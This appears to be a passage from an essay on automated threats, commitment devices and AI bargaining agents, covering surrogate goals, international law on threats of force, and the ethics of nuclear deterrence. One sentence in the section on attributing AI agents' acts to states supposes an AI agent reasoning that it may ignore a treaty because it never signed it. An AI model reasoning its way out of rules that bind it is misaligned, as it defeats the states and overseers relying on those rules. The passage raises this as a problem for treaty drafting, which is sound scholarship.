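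Leaders could not easily do this themselves. If an extortionist threatened to burn money, they would have every reason to refuse, so the extortionist would go back to threatening the grid. It will switch to the harmless threat only if it believes the agent will treat that threat as seriously as the real one. Even then, it has no positive reason to switch. The country could supply one by making its agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but then an extortionist who had not heard about the surrogate goal would be more likely to attack.

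Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models and tested them on 101 scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much worse than two other methods. One was to train the model to answer both kinds of threat alike. The other used three separate prompts to detect a harmless threat, translate it into the real threat it replaces, and respond to the translation. The last prompt leaves out the original, so the model cannot dismiss the threat as harmless. Both methods were about equally good at making responses to the two kinds of threat match, but the three-prompt method changed the model's other behavior less. The scenarios involved threats against the AI agent's user, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how a state's negotiating system would behave.

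A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals are one kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct other safe Pareto improvements for the game of Chicken. In their version, each player loses 9 if both dare and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

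Each player might expect to win and get 5. Neither would then agree to toss a coin for who dares, because the toss is worth only 3 on average. Instead, they agree to play with tokens. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and binding commitments turn the result into real actions and payments:

| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
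|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When both write "dare," for example, a random draw makes them collide five times in 12 and swerve otherwise. The extra payoff in the other rows comes from an action that player 2 would never choose on its own. By conceding completely, player 2 gets 0 and lets player 1 take 8, a larger total than any other outcome would give them to share. Player 1 can then pay player 2 enough to leave both at least as well off as before.

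Every token payoff is half the ordinary payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons for each choice as before. Someone who is sure of winning still gets 5, and anyone with doubts does better than in the ordinary game. This depends on the players treating the token game as they would the real one, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume. A government would need to test that assumption most.

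### When a deadlock has already happened

Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. Each side's program makes its usual demand, but if the demands are incompatible and the other side's program can also renegotiate, the programs look for an outcome that both sides prefer to the conflict.

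According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one such scheme leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. In the river dispute, that would guarantee A 50 units and B 33. The remaining 17 might go to waste, but both sides would do far better than if they wrecked each other's dams. Neither side would gain by refusing, since it could have had the same amount by giving in.

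The river also shows why this is not a complete solution. When the alternative is war, A has a reason to keep its demand modest. Under renegotiation, A gets at least 50 however much it demands, so it may as well demand all the water and hope that B gives way. If B doesn't, B gets nothing. The Center lists such inflated demands among its open problems. A state that expects them may refuse to take part unless it can confirm that its rival would have demanded the same without renegotiation.

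The two sides may also prefer different improvements. One might want a failed threat to end in a trade embargo, while the other might prefer a cyberattack on empty buildings. They would then have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. The Center says the conditions under which both sides would choose the same improvement rest on assumptions that need more study.

Domestic politics could be just as hard. A government with a surrogate goal might have to explain why it gave up territory to stop a rival from burning money. It could truthfully say that the rival would otherwise have threatened its power grid, but voters would see only the money and the lost territory.

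A state may also lose this option if it waits too long. The Center argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and it worries that developers could rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values. A state that commits never to give in could also rule them out, because an extortionist who threatens it anyway has no better chance of success with a harmless threat than with one against the power grid.

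## The law on automated threats and on pledges of restraint

Under international law, some threats are lawful and others are violations even if no attack follows. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The Charter allows force in self-defense after an armed attack (Article 51) and when the Security Council authorizes it.

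The UN Charter does not define a threat of force, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, partly filled this gap in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons (ICJ 1996). It advised that a threat is unlawful whenever the force threatened would be unlawful. A state therefore may not threaten force to take another state's territory or to dictate that state's political or economic course. It may announce that it will defend itself, as long as the defense would be lawful.

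### What the Court left undecided

The judges found, by 11 votes to three, that no general ban on nuclear weapons existed. They also thought using such weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Reinicke (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Question* that they split 7–7 on the main question, so the president's casting vote settled it. Their answer was that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but that they could not reach a definitive conclusion about an extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake.

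The Court neither condemned nor approved nuclear deterrence. It reasoned that a deterrent policy needs a credible intention to use the weapons, and that the policy's legality depends on the particular use a state has in mind. It also declined to rule on reprisals during a war, except to note that they would have to be proportionate.

This gap matters for a system like Perimeter. If the enemy's missiles have all landed and the government is dead, a launch may no longer defend anybody, and critics could call it revenge. The state's defenders could answer that a launch might prevent further strikes, and that no case better fits the extreme circumstance the Court described.

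### What counts as a threat

In June 2000 two Surinamese navy boats approached an oil rig drilling with Guyana's permission in waters that both countries claimed. An officer ordered the rig to leave within 12 hours or "the consequences will be yours." The rig left. An arbitral tribunal ruled in *Guyana/Suriname* (2007) that the order was an unlawful threat of force.

The officer testified that he would not have used force and had neither instructions nor suitable weapons to do so. The arbitrators relied mainly on witnesses from the rig, who had understood him to be threatening an armed attack. A state that falsely claimed to have automated its missiles could therefore still break the law.

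Suriname also argued that it was enforcing its own laws, and that its order was a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal step that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The arbitrators replied that countermeasures may not involve force. That rule would forbid a system that bombed a rival for breaching an AI treaty, unless the breach was itself an armed attack or the Security Council had authorized the bombing. An automatic tariff would be much easier to justify.

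Scholars disagree about whether a threat must include a demand. The most quoted definition, by the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, describes a promise to use force if another government rejects certain demands. In *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law*, Roscini (2007) objects that a delirious dictator who announces that he will annihilate a country, without demanding anything, is also threatening it. He defines a threat as an explicit or implicit promise of future, unlawful armed force that depends on the threatener's will, so a state that tells another that a third is about to attack it is only giving a warning.

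Roscini's test is most sensibly applied to a government's decision to build and turn on a machine that it cannot switch off. The government might claim that it is only warning others, not threatening them, because the launch no longer depends on its will. But the danger exists because of that earlier decision. A fair baseline for an offer likewise leaves out the sender's own earlier acts.

Tests of credibility may also need adjusting. The international mission that investigated the 2008 war in Georgia considered a threat credible when it appears rational that a state may carry it out. Applied literally, that test would miss automated threats, which are meant to be believed even when no rational leader would carry them out.

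### A system that nobody has announced

A secret automated launcher is probably not a threat. Roscini points out that a threat can coerce only a target that knows about it, and states often keep their plans and preparations secret. Owning the launcher is not illegal in itself either. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting a state's armaments beyond the limits it has accepted.

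Partial disclosure is harder to classify. An official might hint that the country's response to an invasion is "out of our hands," or intelligence officers might deliberately leak the design, and either act would communicate a threat without announcing it. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021, it denied planning to invade and insisted that it was free to station forces on its own territory. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried for decades to write a definition that would cover such conduct. Its 1991 draft covered any measure giving a government "good reason" to believe that another was seriously contemplating aggression, but the commission dropped the provision in 1995 as too vague.

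These rules give a state with an unlawful trigger a reason to hide it, although hidden triggers are the most dangerous kind.

### When a trigger fits self-defense

To apply the ICJ's rule to an announced system, a lawyer must ask whether the programmed attack would be lawful when the trigger occurred. The answer differs among four systems from earlier examples.

| Trigger | Programmed response | Likely status of the threat |
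|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion on the state's own soil | Nuclear retaliation | Unsettled, because the Court left open cases in which survival is at stake |
| NATO aircraft deploy to defend Estonia from a Russian invasion | A nuclear attack on Europe | Unlawful, because NATO would be defending the victim of an armed attack |
| A rival's computing power for AI passes a threshold | Bombing of its data centers | Unlawful, because buying chips is not an armed attack |
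| A uranium plant stays open against the Security Council's demands | Bombing that the Council has authorized | Lawful within the terms of the authorization |

Supporters of sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance call it self-defense. Some governments claim a right to strike before an attack lands, but usually only when it is imminent, and a growing stock of chips is far from an imminent attack. Cyber sabotage might do too little damage to count as force but could still violate the separate ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Milanovic writes in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* that coercion can mean extorting a concession through threats or harm, or depriving a state of control over its own choices. A system that threatened to shut down a foreign power grid could fit the first meaning, and one that shut it down could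 fit the second.

### Judging necessity and proportion in advance

Even after a real armed attack, a state may use only the force that is necessary to respond and proportionate to the attack. A programmer has to make both judgments before anyone knows what the attack will look like.

Some automated responses are easy to justify in advance. A system that shoots down incoming missiles destroys little else. A programmer could also scale a counterattack to the attack, so that one explosion at sea would not trigger the same launch as fifty explosions over cities. The UN Charter does not require a human to make the decision.

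Necessity is harder to program because it depends on facts that may be unrelated to the size of the explosion. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. A system programmed to respond to every incoming missile with force would have launched a counterattack, even though India had not intended to attack.

Good intentions would not necessarily excuse a state whose machine responded to a false alarm. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that it had suffered an armed attack, and described the test of necessity as "strict and objective." A state that had acted on a false alarm would struggle to meet that standard. Lawyers still debate whether an honest and reasonable mistake should lessen or remove the state's responsibility.

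Article 51 also requires a state to report its self-defense to the Security Council immediately, and preserves the Council's authority to step in. If the Council arranged a cease-fire, a system that nobody could stop might keep fighting. The state could reduce this problem by programming a short campaign that ends automatically.

A much older treaty, a 1907 Hague convention, took a similar approach to machines that act on their own. It bars navies from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Perimeter was designed to work the opposite way, since a loss of contact helped to trigger it.

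Erskine and Miller find that current talks on regulating military AI concentrate on its use in battle and neglect its role in starting wars. No treaty specifically forbids a state from automating its decision to use force. States' promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control are political, and the General Assembly's resolution on the subject is not legally binding.

### Threats meant to terrify civilians

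The Arms Control Association explains that a threat has to comply with the law of war as well as the UN Charter. A state that was lawfully defending itself could still act unlawfully by threatening to destroy a city.

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also contains a more specific ban, on acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. In 2006 a UN tribunal upheld the conviction of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for a campaign of shelling and sniping against the people of Sarajevo. The judges held that the prosecution had to prove this purpose, but not that civilians had actually been terrorized. The case concerned attacks, so it is little guide to how a court would treat a threat that nobody carried out.

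The ban on terror applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a deterrent system that stood unused in peacetime. A government would also argue that the system's primary purpose was to deter an attack and that any terror was a side effect. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and Britain and France say the rules it introduced do not apply to nuclear weapons. Many lawyers nevertheless regard the ban as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

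How a state publicizes its machine could therefore affect the legal case against that state. In the Estonia scenario, the war has already begun and the Russian threat covers civilian targets. Russia could more easily present the threat as deterrence if it told NATO's generals about the machine in private. A campaign of videos of burning European cities, meant to make voters demand surrender, would come much closer to what the protocol forbids.

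### Who answers when the machine acts

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. The main statement of these rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Attributing an act to a state does not require proof that the state intended it.

AI creates a difficulty because the commission's commentary describes an act of state as involving an action or omission by "a human being or group." If an AI agent chose a target that no official had considered, a government might claim that the attack was not its act. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi call this a responsibility gap. They answer that the commentary requires only *some* human action, and that people will usually have deployed, configured or instructed the agent. An automated missile system is a simpler case, because officers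 installed it and switched it on.

Lawyers could attribute an AI agent's conduct to a state in several ways without treating the agent as a legal person:

- **Dependence.** The agent runs on computing power that the state supplies, so it may count as part of the state in practice.
- **Control.** The state gives the agent its instructions and can stop an operation while it is under way.
- **Adoption.** The state acknowledges the agent's conduct and accepts it as its own.

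Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer this approach over making the agent a legal person, which could separate it from the state that the treaty is meant to bind. They also suggest writing the attribution rule into the treaty. Otherwise an agent might reason that it is free to ignore the treaty because it neither signed it nor acts for anyone who did. The treaty could also make each party responsible for any AI agent operating from its territory. Even without such a clause, a state would have to take reasonable care to prevent private agents from harming other countries.

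The test of control suits a treaty-following agent better than an automated threat, because the agent can have an off switch. The armed forces' decision to activate an automated launcher is by itself an act of the state, so a government's argument that it had no control over a launcher it could not stop should fail.

The government might instead plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control that make compliance impossible. The commission's articles deny this excuse to a state that assumed the risk of the event, and a state that deliberately removed its override has done almost exactly that.

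These rules determine whose act it was only after someone has established the facts. Investigators could trace a missile to its launcher fairly easily, but they might never prove whose AI agent had entered a power grid.

### Promises that bind a state

A state can bind itself legally without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these public statements had bound France, though nobody had accepted them or offered anything in return, and that the dispute was therefore over.

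Six of the 15 judges disagreed, and critics have doubted that France meant to bind itself legally. But the judgment established that a public promise can create a legal duty if the state intended one. In 1996, the ICJ quoted the judgment's statement that "trust and confidence are inherent in international co-operation."

In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations that can legally bind a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make such declarations, orally or in writing. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubtful wording must be read narrowly. The state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's own terms, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

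China's no-first-use pledge is public, clearly worded and often repeated, so it meets several of these conditions, but it is unclear whether China intends a legal obligation or a political one. India's pledge is weaker on this point, since its defense minister has publicly left the pledge's future open.

A 1986 International Court of Justice ruling suggests caution about treating China's and India's pledges of restraint as legally binding. Before the case, which concerned Mali's border with Burkina Faso, Mali's president told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's decision even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The judges held that this statement did not bind Mali, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. China and India could likewise sign a treaty if other states would join them.

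A no-first-use lock could strengthen the legal case that a state's pledge is binding. Its rule would have to be specific enough for a machine to apply, and building the lock would be evidence that the state meant to be bound. If the state could change the rule only after, say, five years' public notice, that period could also set the legal terms for withdrawing the pledge.

The law is much less useful to a state that wants to bind itself to a threat. Under the commission's principles, a declaration is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the ban on aggression. A state can legally oblige itself to defend an ally, but a promise to bomb a rival's data centers would not create a legal duty to do so.

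A treaty can bind states to either restraint or mutual defense, but a restraint treaty should specify whether it still applies when a party is under attack. The ICJ did not think that states had meant environmental treaties to deprive them of their right to self-defense. A government under attack might make the same argument about a vague ban on AI weapons, and a treaty-following agent might accept it.

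### Promises made under threat

Rivals may want to force a state with a reliable lock to disarm. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If Russia used an unlawful automated threat to make Estonia sign a treaty giving up its defenses, the treaty would not bind Estonia.

Lawful force can still produce a valid treaty. For example, a state that defeats an invader may impose a treaty limiting the invader's army. If the parties disagree about which side was defending itself, someone has to decide. In a 1973 case, Iceland suggested that it had accepted a fishing agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The Court agreed that a coerced treaty would be void, but it found no evidence to support Iceland's vague charge.

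Economic pressure is a weaker ground for voiding a treaty, because Article 52 covers only force. The conference that drafted the convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding treaties. Still, when President Trump threatened Denmark with trade measures to obtain Greenland, the lawyer Donald Rothwell told SBS that the measures would raise real questions about the legality of any treaty ceding the island.

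The commission's 2006 principles have no equivalent of Article 52 for coerced unilateral pledges. A lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies, but a coerced state would have a stronger case if it had signed a treaty.

Automation makes this protection less useful. A void treaty never has legal force, but a lock the victim installed under it would stay shut. The designers could make the lock open on a court order, though the coercing state would have strong reason to refuse such a clause.

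### How far practice follows the law

On paper, the law clearly favors pledges of restraint over threats. A state may almost always promise not to attack, and it can make the promise legally binding. It may threaten force only when using it would be lawful, which rules out most compellence. The difference is smallest for threats to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which nuclear powers value most.

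The law has much less effect on threats in practice. Guyana won its argument about Suriname's threat but received no compensation, because it had not proved its losses. The arbitrators also declined to order Suriname not to repeat the threat, since their decision on the border had settled the matter. The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* (2026) describes repeated nuclear threats by Vladimir Putin over Ukraine and remarks in which Trump tried to use nuclear weapons as leverage in the war in Iran. It urges non-nuclear states to object even when the threat comes from an ally. The treaty banning nuclear weapons forbids threatening to use them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

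The Greenland dispute shows a similar gap. According to Just Security, the Charter ended the old rule that a state could gain territory by conquest, yet Trump raised the possibility of taking the island by force in January 2025. No court had ruled against him by the time he stepped back from that possibility, which Just Security dates to a speech in Davos a year later.

Pledges of restraint also have a mixed record. France stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1974, although it had already decided to do so. When it announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. A state can comply with the wording of a pledge while continuing much of the activity that worried its neighbors.

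A country facing an unlawful automated threat has few lawful ways to remove it. It can complain to the Security Council, where five nuclear powers hold vetoes, or it can impose sanctions. It generally cannot lawfully bomb the system, because a threat is not an armed attack. It might argue that a system ready to fire within minutes makes an attack permanently imminent. If other states accepted that argument, the same reasoning would justify striking any country that keeps missiles on high alert.

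## The ethics of machine-held threats and of binding restraint

The International Court of Justice could not settle whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Many philosophers who wrote about deterrence in the 1980s thought destroying an enemy's cities would be morally wrong even in that case, but they disagreed about whether a government could be right to threaten it. Automating the threat complicates the question, because nobody has to decide to kill anyone when the threat is carried out.

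### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it would be wrong to retaliate but right to intend to, since the intention would very probably prevent the attack.

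This contradicts what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. We think a man who sets out to commit murder, and fails only because his victim has just died of a heart attack, is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional hardly changes this. A man who intends to kill his neighbor the next time the neighbor insults him is no better if the neighbor happens to stay polite.

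Kavka answers that we judge most intentions by the acts they lead to because those acts are their only important effects. An intention meant to deter also changes what the opponent does, and if it works, the threatened act never happens. The person who forms it may have no desire to carry it out. In a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka kept the principle for ordinary intentions but made an exception for cases like this one.

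Kavka also saw that a good and rational person could not simply decide to intend to retaliate, knowing she would have conclusive reasons not to act on that intention. She would first have to make herself worse, perhaps through a program of reeducation that left her vengeful, and Kavka thought she might be right to try. He noted that she could avoid this by handing the retaliation to someone already known to be vengeful, or to a machine.

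### Replies to Kavka

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is rational to carry it out. If the same holds for morality, the paradox disappears. Kavka's toxin puzzle challenges this argument. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to spend tomorrow afternoon drinking a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have been paid, you have no reason to drink.

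Gauthier still thought you should drink the toxin. But in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he withdrew part of his defense of deterrence. He asked whether keeping a commitment leaves you better off than if you had never made it. A farmer who gets help with his harvest by promising help in return is better off than if he had harvested alone, even after he keeps his word. But if a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbor helps, and the neighbor ignores him, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. He no longer has a usable lane, whereas without the threat he would have kept maintaining it alone.

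Gauthier allowed that a general policy of making threats can be beneficial, as when a company always retaliates against competitors who cut prices. But he thought no policy's benefits could outweigh the harm of carrying out an "apocalyptic threat," so he concluded that a rational person cannot sincerely make one. By this reasoning, leaders can rationally keep many promises of restraint, but can bind themselves to destroy the world only with outside help. Gauthier's example of such help was having yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin, and automating a nuclear threat is a similar arrangement.

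Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Lewis thought that if the officers in the missile fields really had such an intention, they would be both benefactors and fiends, and he saw no need for a single verdict on them.

Lewis thought the case was imaginary. After a real attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack might destroy unfired missiles or stop the war. Launching might be the best gamble available. Officers therefore need only intend to retaliate if, and as far as, it would be right, and Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter. He thought officers who intended more would be a needless danger and should lose their posts.

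McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposed nuclear deterrence but thought that the argument from wrongful intentions was a poor reason to do so. He imagined two countries facing the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's have avoided deciding whether to. If the enemy has a 2 percent chance of attacking Sinceria and a 10 percent chance of attacking Incertia, and Incertia's leaders would retaliate half the time, then Sinceria is 2 percent likely to use its weapons and Incertia 5 percent. Yet under the argument only Sinceria's policy is wrong, because only its leaders intend to retaliate.

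McMahan concluded that the wrong in supporting nuclear deterrence lies in the risk citizens take that their government will commit genocide in their name. He called this a powerful objection but not an absolute one, because giving up deterrence might have far worse consequences.

### The absolute objection

*Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, 1987) concludes that deterrence is unjustifiable. In a 1982 article, Germain Grisez, a Catholic moral philosopher, had already identified the problem as "the precise intent to kill" included in the American threat. He objected to this intent regardless of whether the weapons were nuclear or meant to deter. In a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he said that everyone who shares this intent should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent at once.

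One objection is that this makes threatening as wrong as killing. McMahan argued that if the ban on intending massacre is absolute, like the ban on massacre, then running a successful deterrent is as wrong as using the weapons. If the ban is not absolute, the benefits of deterrence might outweigh it. He suspected that many who accepted the argument did not really believe its conclusion. The American Catholic bishops, for example, condemned any intention to kill the innocent but gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance."

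Finnis and his colleagues accepted the conclusion, so a charge of inconsistency does not apply to them. Johnson made a more fundamental criticism in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, a review of their book and another. He found their argument compelling within its own framework, but thought they had turned a principle with historical and prudential origins into an absolute one.

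### Does a machine remove the wrong?

If threatening to retaliate is wrong because it involves intending to kill, giving the threat to a machine might seem to remove the wrong. Kavka wrote that an automatic retaliator has no intentions, and that the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack and at most "to risk being the initiator of a physical process" that may end in massacre. For Kavka, whether that is wrong depends on whether the risk is justified.

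This is too generous to the person who switches on the machine. A homeowner who rigs a shotgun to fire at anyone who opens his front door cannot excuse himself by saying he was away when it went off, because he chose whom it would shoot and when.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that if retaliating would be wrong, it is also wrong to build a device that forces one to retaliate, at least if there is a real chance of attack. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed that such threats are wrong but thought this argument assumed what it was meant to prove. Anyone who accepts Kavka's case for deterrence has already accepted some risk of wrongful retaliation, and the machine only fixes the size of that risk.

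Dworkin offered a better test, based on two imaginary defenses. One redirects half of all incoming missiles to targets its owner has chosen, the enemy's cities. The other sends half of them back to their launch sites. If those sites are near the enemy's cities, both defenses might kill the same number of civilians. But if the enemy evacuated its cities, the owner of the first defense would have to choose new targets, because his plan works only if civilians are in danger. The owner of the second wouldn't have to change anything.

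A launcher aimed at cities fails this test even if no human ever orders it to fire, because the intention is evident in the target list and in every update that keeps the launcher aimed at people. One aimed at remote missile fields might pass.

Kavka granted that the two owners have different values, but thought both might be acting permissibly. He argued that if dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure passersby. The comparison is weak, because throwing the dynamite would save you just as well if the street were empty, whereas threatening an empty city would not deter much.

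Kavka's own account of group intentions creates another difficulty for him. He suggested that a nation collectively intends to do something if it has the means, has a plan to use them, and would be likely to carry out the plan. A state with a working automatic launcher meets all three conditions, so on this account it intends to retaliate even if its citizens, officers and president all sincerely hope that the machine never fires.

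The machine spares missile crews from having to be ready to kill millions, and leaders from having to make themselves vengeful. McMahan, however, thought that the moral corruption of a few officials mattered little compared with the possible deaths of the people they threatened. The machine also removes the last chance for someone to refuse. Lewis's defense of real deterrence depended on a commander who would retaliate only if it seemed right, and a launcher that fires regardless is the kind of needless danger he condemned.

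On the absolutist view, the wrongful acts are the decision to switch the machine on and every later decision to leave it on, rather than the launch. On the other views, switching it on is wrong if it imposes too much risk on innocent people.

### Counting the expected deaths

Suppose that over the next 30 years a state without a deterrent faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people. With an automatic retaliation device, the chance of war falls to 1 percent, but a war would kill 300 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 million without the device and 3 million with it. The device lowers expected deaths as long as the chance of war with it stays below about 3.3 percent, because 3.3 percent of 300 million is about 10 million.

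Accidents also count toward that limit. With the 1 percent yearly chance of a false launch used earlier, the device would exceed the limit in the fourth year.

The state could also rely on ordinary deterrence, with people deciding whether to fire. Suppose this left a 2 percent chance of war and a war would kill 200 million people on average, because leaders might hold back. Expected deaths would be 4 million, and the machine would be better only if it kept the chance of war below 1.3 percent. Comparing the machine with having no deterrent makes it look much safer than it is.

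The totals also don't show who would die. Suppose the enemy's attack would kill 100 million of the state's own people and the machine would then kill 200 million people abroad.

| Expected deaths | No device | Device |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own people | 10 million | 1 million |
| People abroad | 0 | 2 million |
| Total | 10 million | 3 million |

A child in the enemy's capital is much worse off because of the device, though she has attacked nobody. Dworkin thought that a state must be able to justify such a risk to the people who bear it. The state could easily justify the threat to the leaders who might order the attack, since they can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but the child has no way to avoid it.

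Kavka considered this too strict. We quarantine people with contagious diseases without showing that they benefit, and we allow cars without showing that people who don't drive benefit overall. He thought a practice could be justified if its benefits to some people sufficiently outweighed its harms to others. But we quarantine people because they might infect others, while the child is at risk only because her death would hurt her government.

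Grisez held that no bad consequence of dismantling the deterrent could justify keeping it, so for him the device would be wrong even if it cut the expected deaths to a few thousand. McMahan would take the reduction in expected deaths into account, but it would have to outweigh his objection to risking genocide in the citizens' name.

Others doubt that the risks and benefits can be calculated reliably. Dworkin quoted a State Department official who, after years of talk about calculated risk, had "never seen a calculation." In 1978 Kavka assumed that one could compare expected benefits. By 1987 he had allowed for cases in which nobody could calculate them reliably, and he proposed a different principle of choice for nuclear deterrence. He still concluded that some form of deterrence could be permissible, but that conclusion is not enough to defend a particular machine whose accident rate nobody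 has measured.

Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, describes a "usability paradox" in which a deterrent requires some prospect of use, but weapons that are too easy to use could lead to highly immoral results. He thinks some risk is unavoidable and the moral task is to lower it. A launcher that needs no human order makes weapons about as usable as they can be, so by this standard a state should build one only if its present deterrent is close to failing.

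### What the threat is for

Even if Kavka is right, his argument covers only threats that prevent something extremely harmful and unjust. The philosopher James Sterba objected that a gunman who says "your money or your life" also hopes never to shoot, and probably will not have to, but his threat is plainly wrong. Kavka agreed that this threat is wrong, because it prevents no injustice. He then supposed that you had stolen the money, and that the gunman needs it back for an operation that will save his child's life. In that case, it is no longer clear that the gunman acts wrongly.

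The moral difference between threats therefore depends mainly on whom they protect and from what. A machine that retaliates against a nuclear attack guards against a great injustice. The Russian machine in the British surveys would protect a conquest, and NATO would be acting justly if it crossed the machine's line. Kavka's exception would not cover that machine, no matter how few people it was likely to kill.

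An automated threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is harder to judge. If the project would soon give the rival the power to dominate or destroy everyone else, sabotage might prevent a grave wrong, and carrying out the threat could be right in itself. Lewis noted that no paradox arises in such cases. But a machine that attacks when computing power passes a threshold would also strike harmless projects.

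In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein distinguishes harming someone to make a wrongful act impossible from threatening harm to discourage it. She writes that a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation that he would not ordinarily be permitted to carry out. Such a threat is easier to accept when the commander can still change his mind. If he gives it to a machine that nobody can stop, he has arranged for the retaliation to happen if the threat fails.

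Programmers could instead limit the machine to proportionate targets. Kavka considered a policy he called Scrupulous Retaliation, under which a state would strike only military and economic targets far from cities. He worried that in an actual war people would be much less scrupulous than they had intended. A machine could hold them to the limit if it controlled every weapon. It would not resolve his other worries, which were that an enemy might move its most valuable assets into cities, that fallout would kill civilians anyway, and that a milder threat might deter less reliably.

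### The people who pay for restraint

A no-first-use lock blocks an act that would normally be wrong and does not require anyone to intend a massacre, so Kavka's paradoxes do not arise. The lock removes one wrong from the state's nuclear policy, but Grisez would still condemn that policy because the state could unlock its weapons and destroy cities after a nuclear attack.

The main moral objection to the lock is that it may leave other people less safe. Suppose it lowers the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people from 2 percent to 1 percent, which saves an expected million lives. But without the nuclear threat, the chance that an enemy invades the state's ally and kills 2 million people rises from 5 percent to 15 percent, which adds an expected 200,000 deaths. The lock prevents far more expected deaths than it adds, but most of the added deaths would be in the ally, which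 may have had no say in adopting the lock.

Dworkin's question applies here too. The state would have to explain to the ally's citizens why they should accept a greater danger of invasion, especially if they had given up building their own nuclear weapons because the state had promised to protect them. It could reasonably reply that the invader, not the lock, would be killing them, and that nobody is entitled to be protected by a threat to massacre a third country's civilians. That reply would be much stronger if the state had consulted its allies, given them years of notice and helped build up their conventional defenses.

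People also value peace and independence differently. McMahan (1986) noted that someone who believed the slogan "better red than dead" might accept a higher risk of Soviet domination for a similar reduction in the risk of nuclear war, and that the slogan might express only a personal preference. A government that locks its weapons makes this choice for its allies as well as its citizens, and the allies nearest the enemy are likely to weigh the risks differently.

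A government also owes its own people protection. As The New York Review of Books described their dilemma, Finnis and his colleagues believed that morality required the West to oppose the Soviet Union but also forbade the intent to kill innocents. They put the prohibition first. *Just Say No*, a critical review in Crisis Magazine, treated their book as a conservative argument for unilateral nuclear disarmament. Under a no-first-use lock, citizens would give up much less protection because their country could still retaliate, though an enemy might jam the lock. A promise never to use an AI advantage could put them in greater danger if their country later had to fight a brutal enemy without it.

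### Binding later governments and voters

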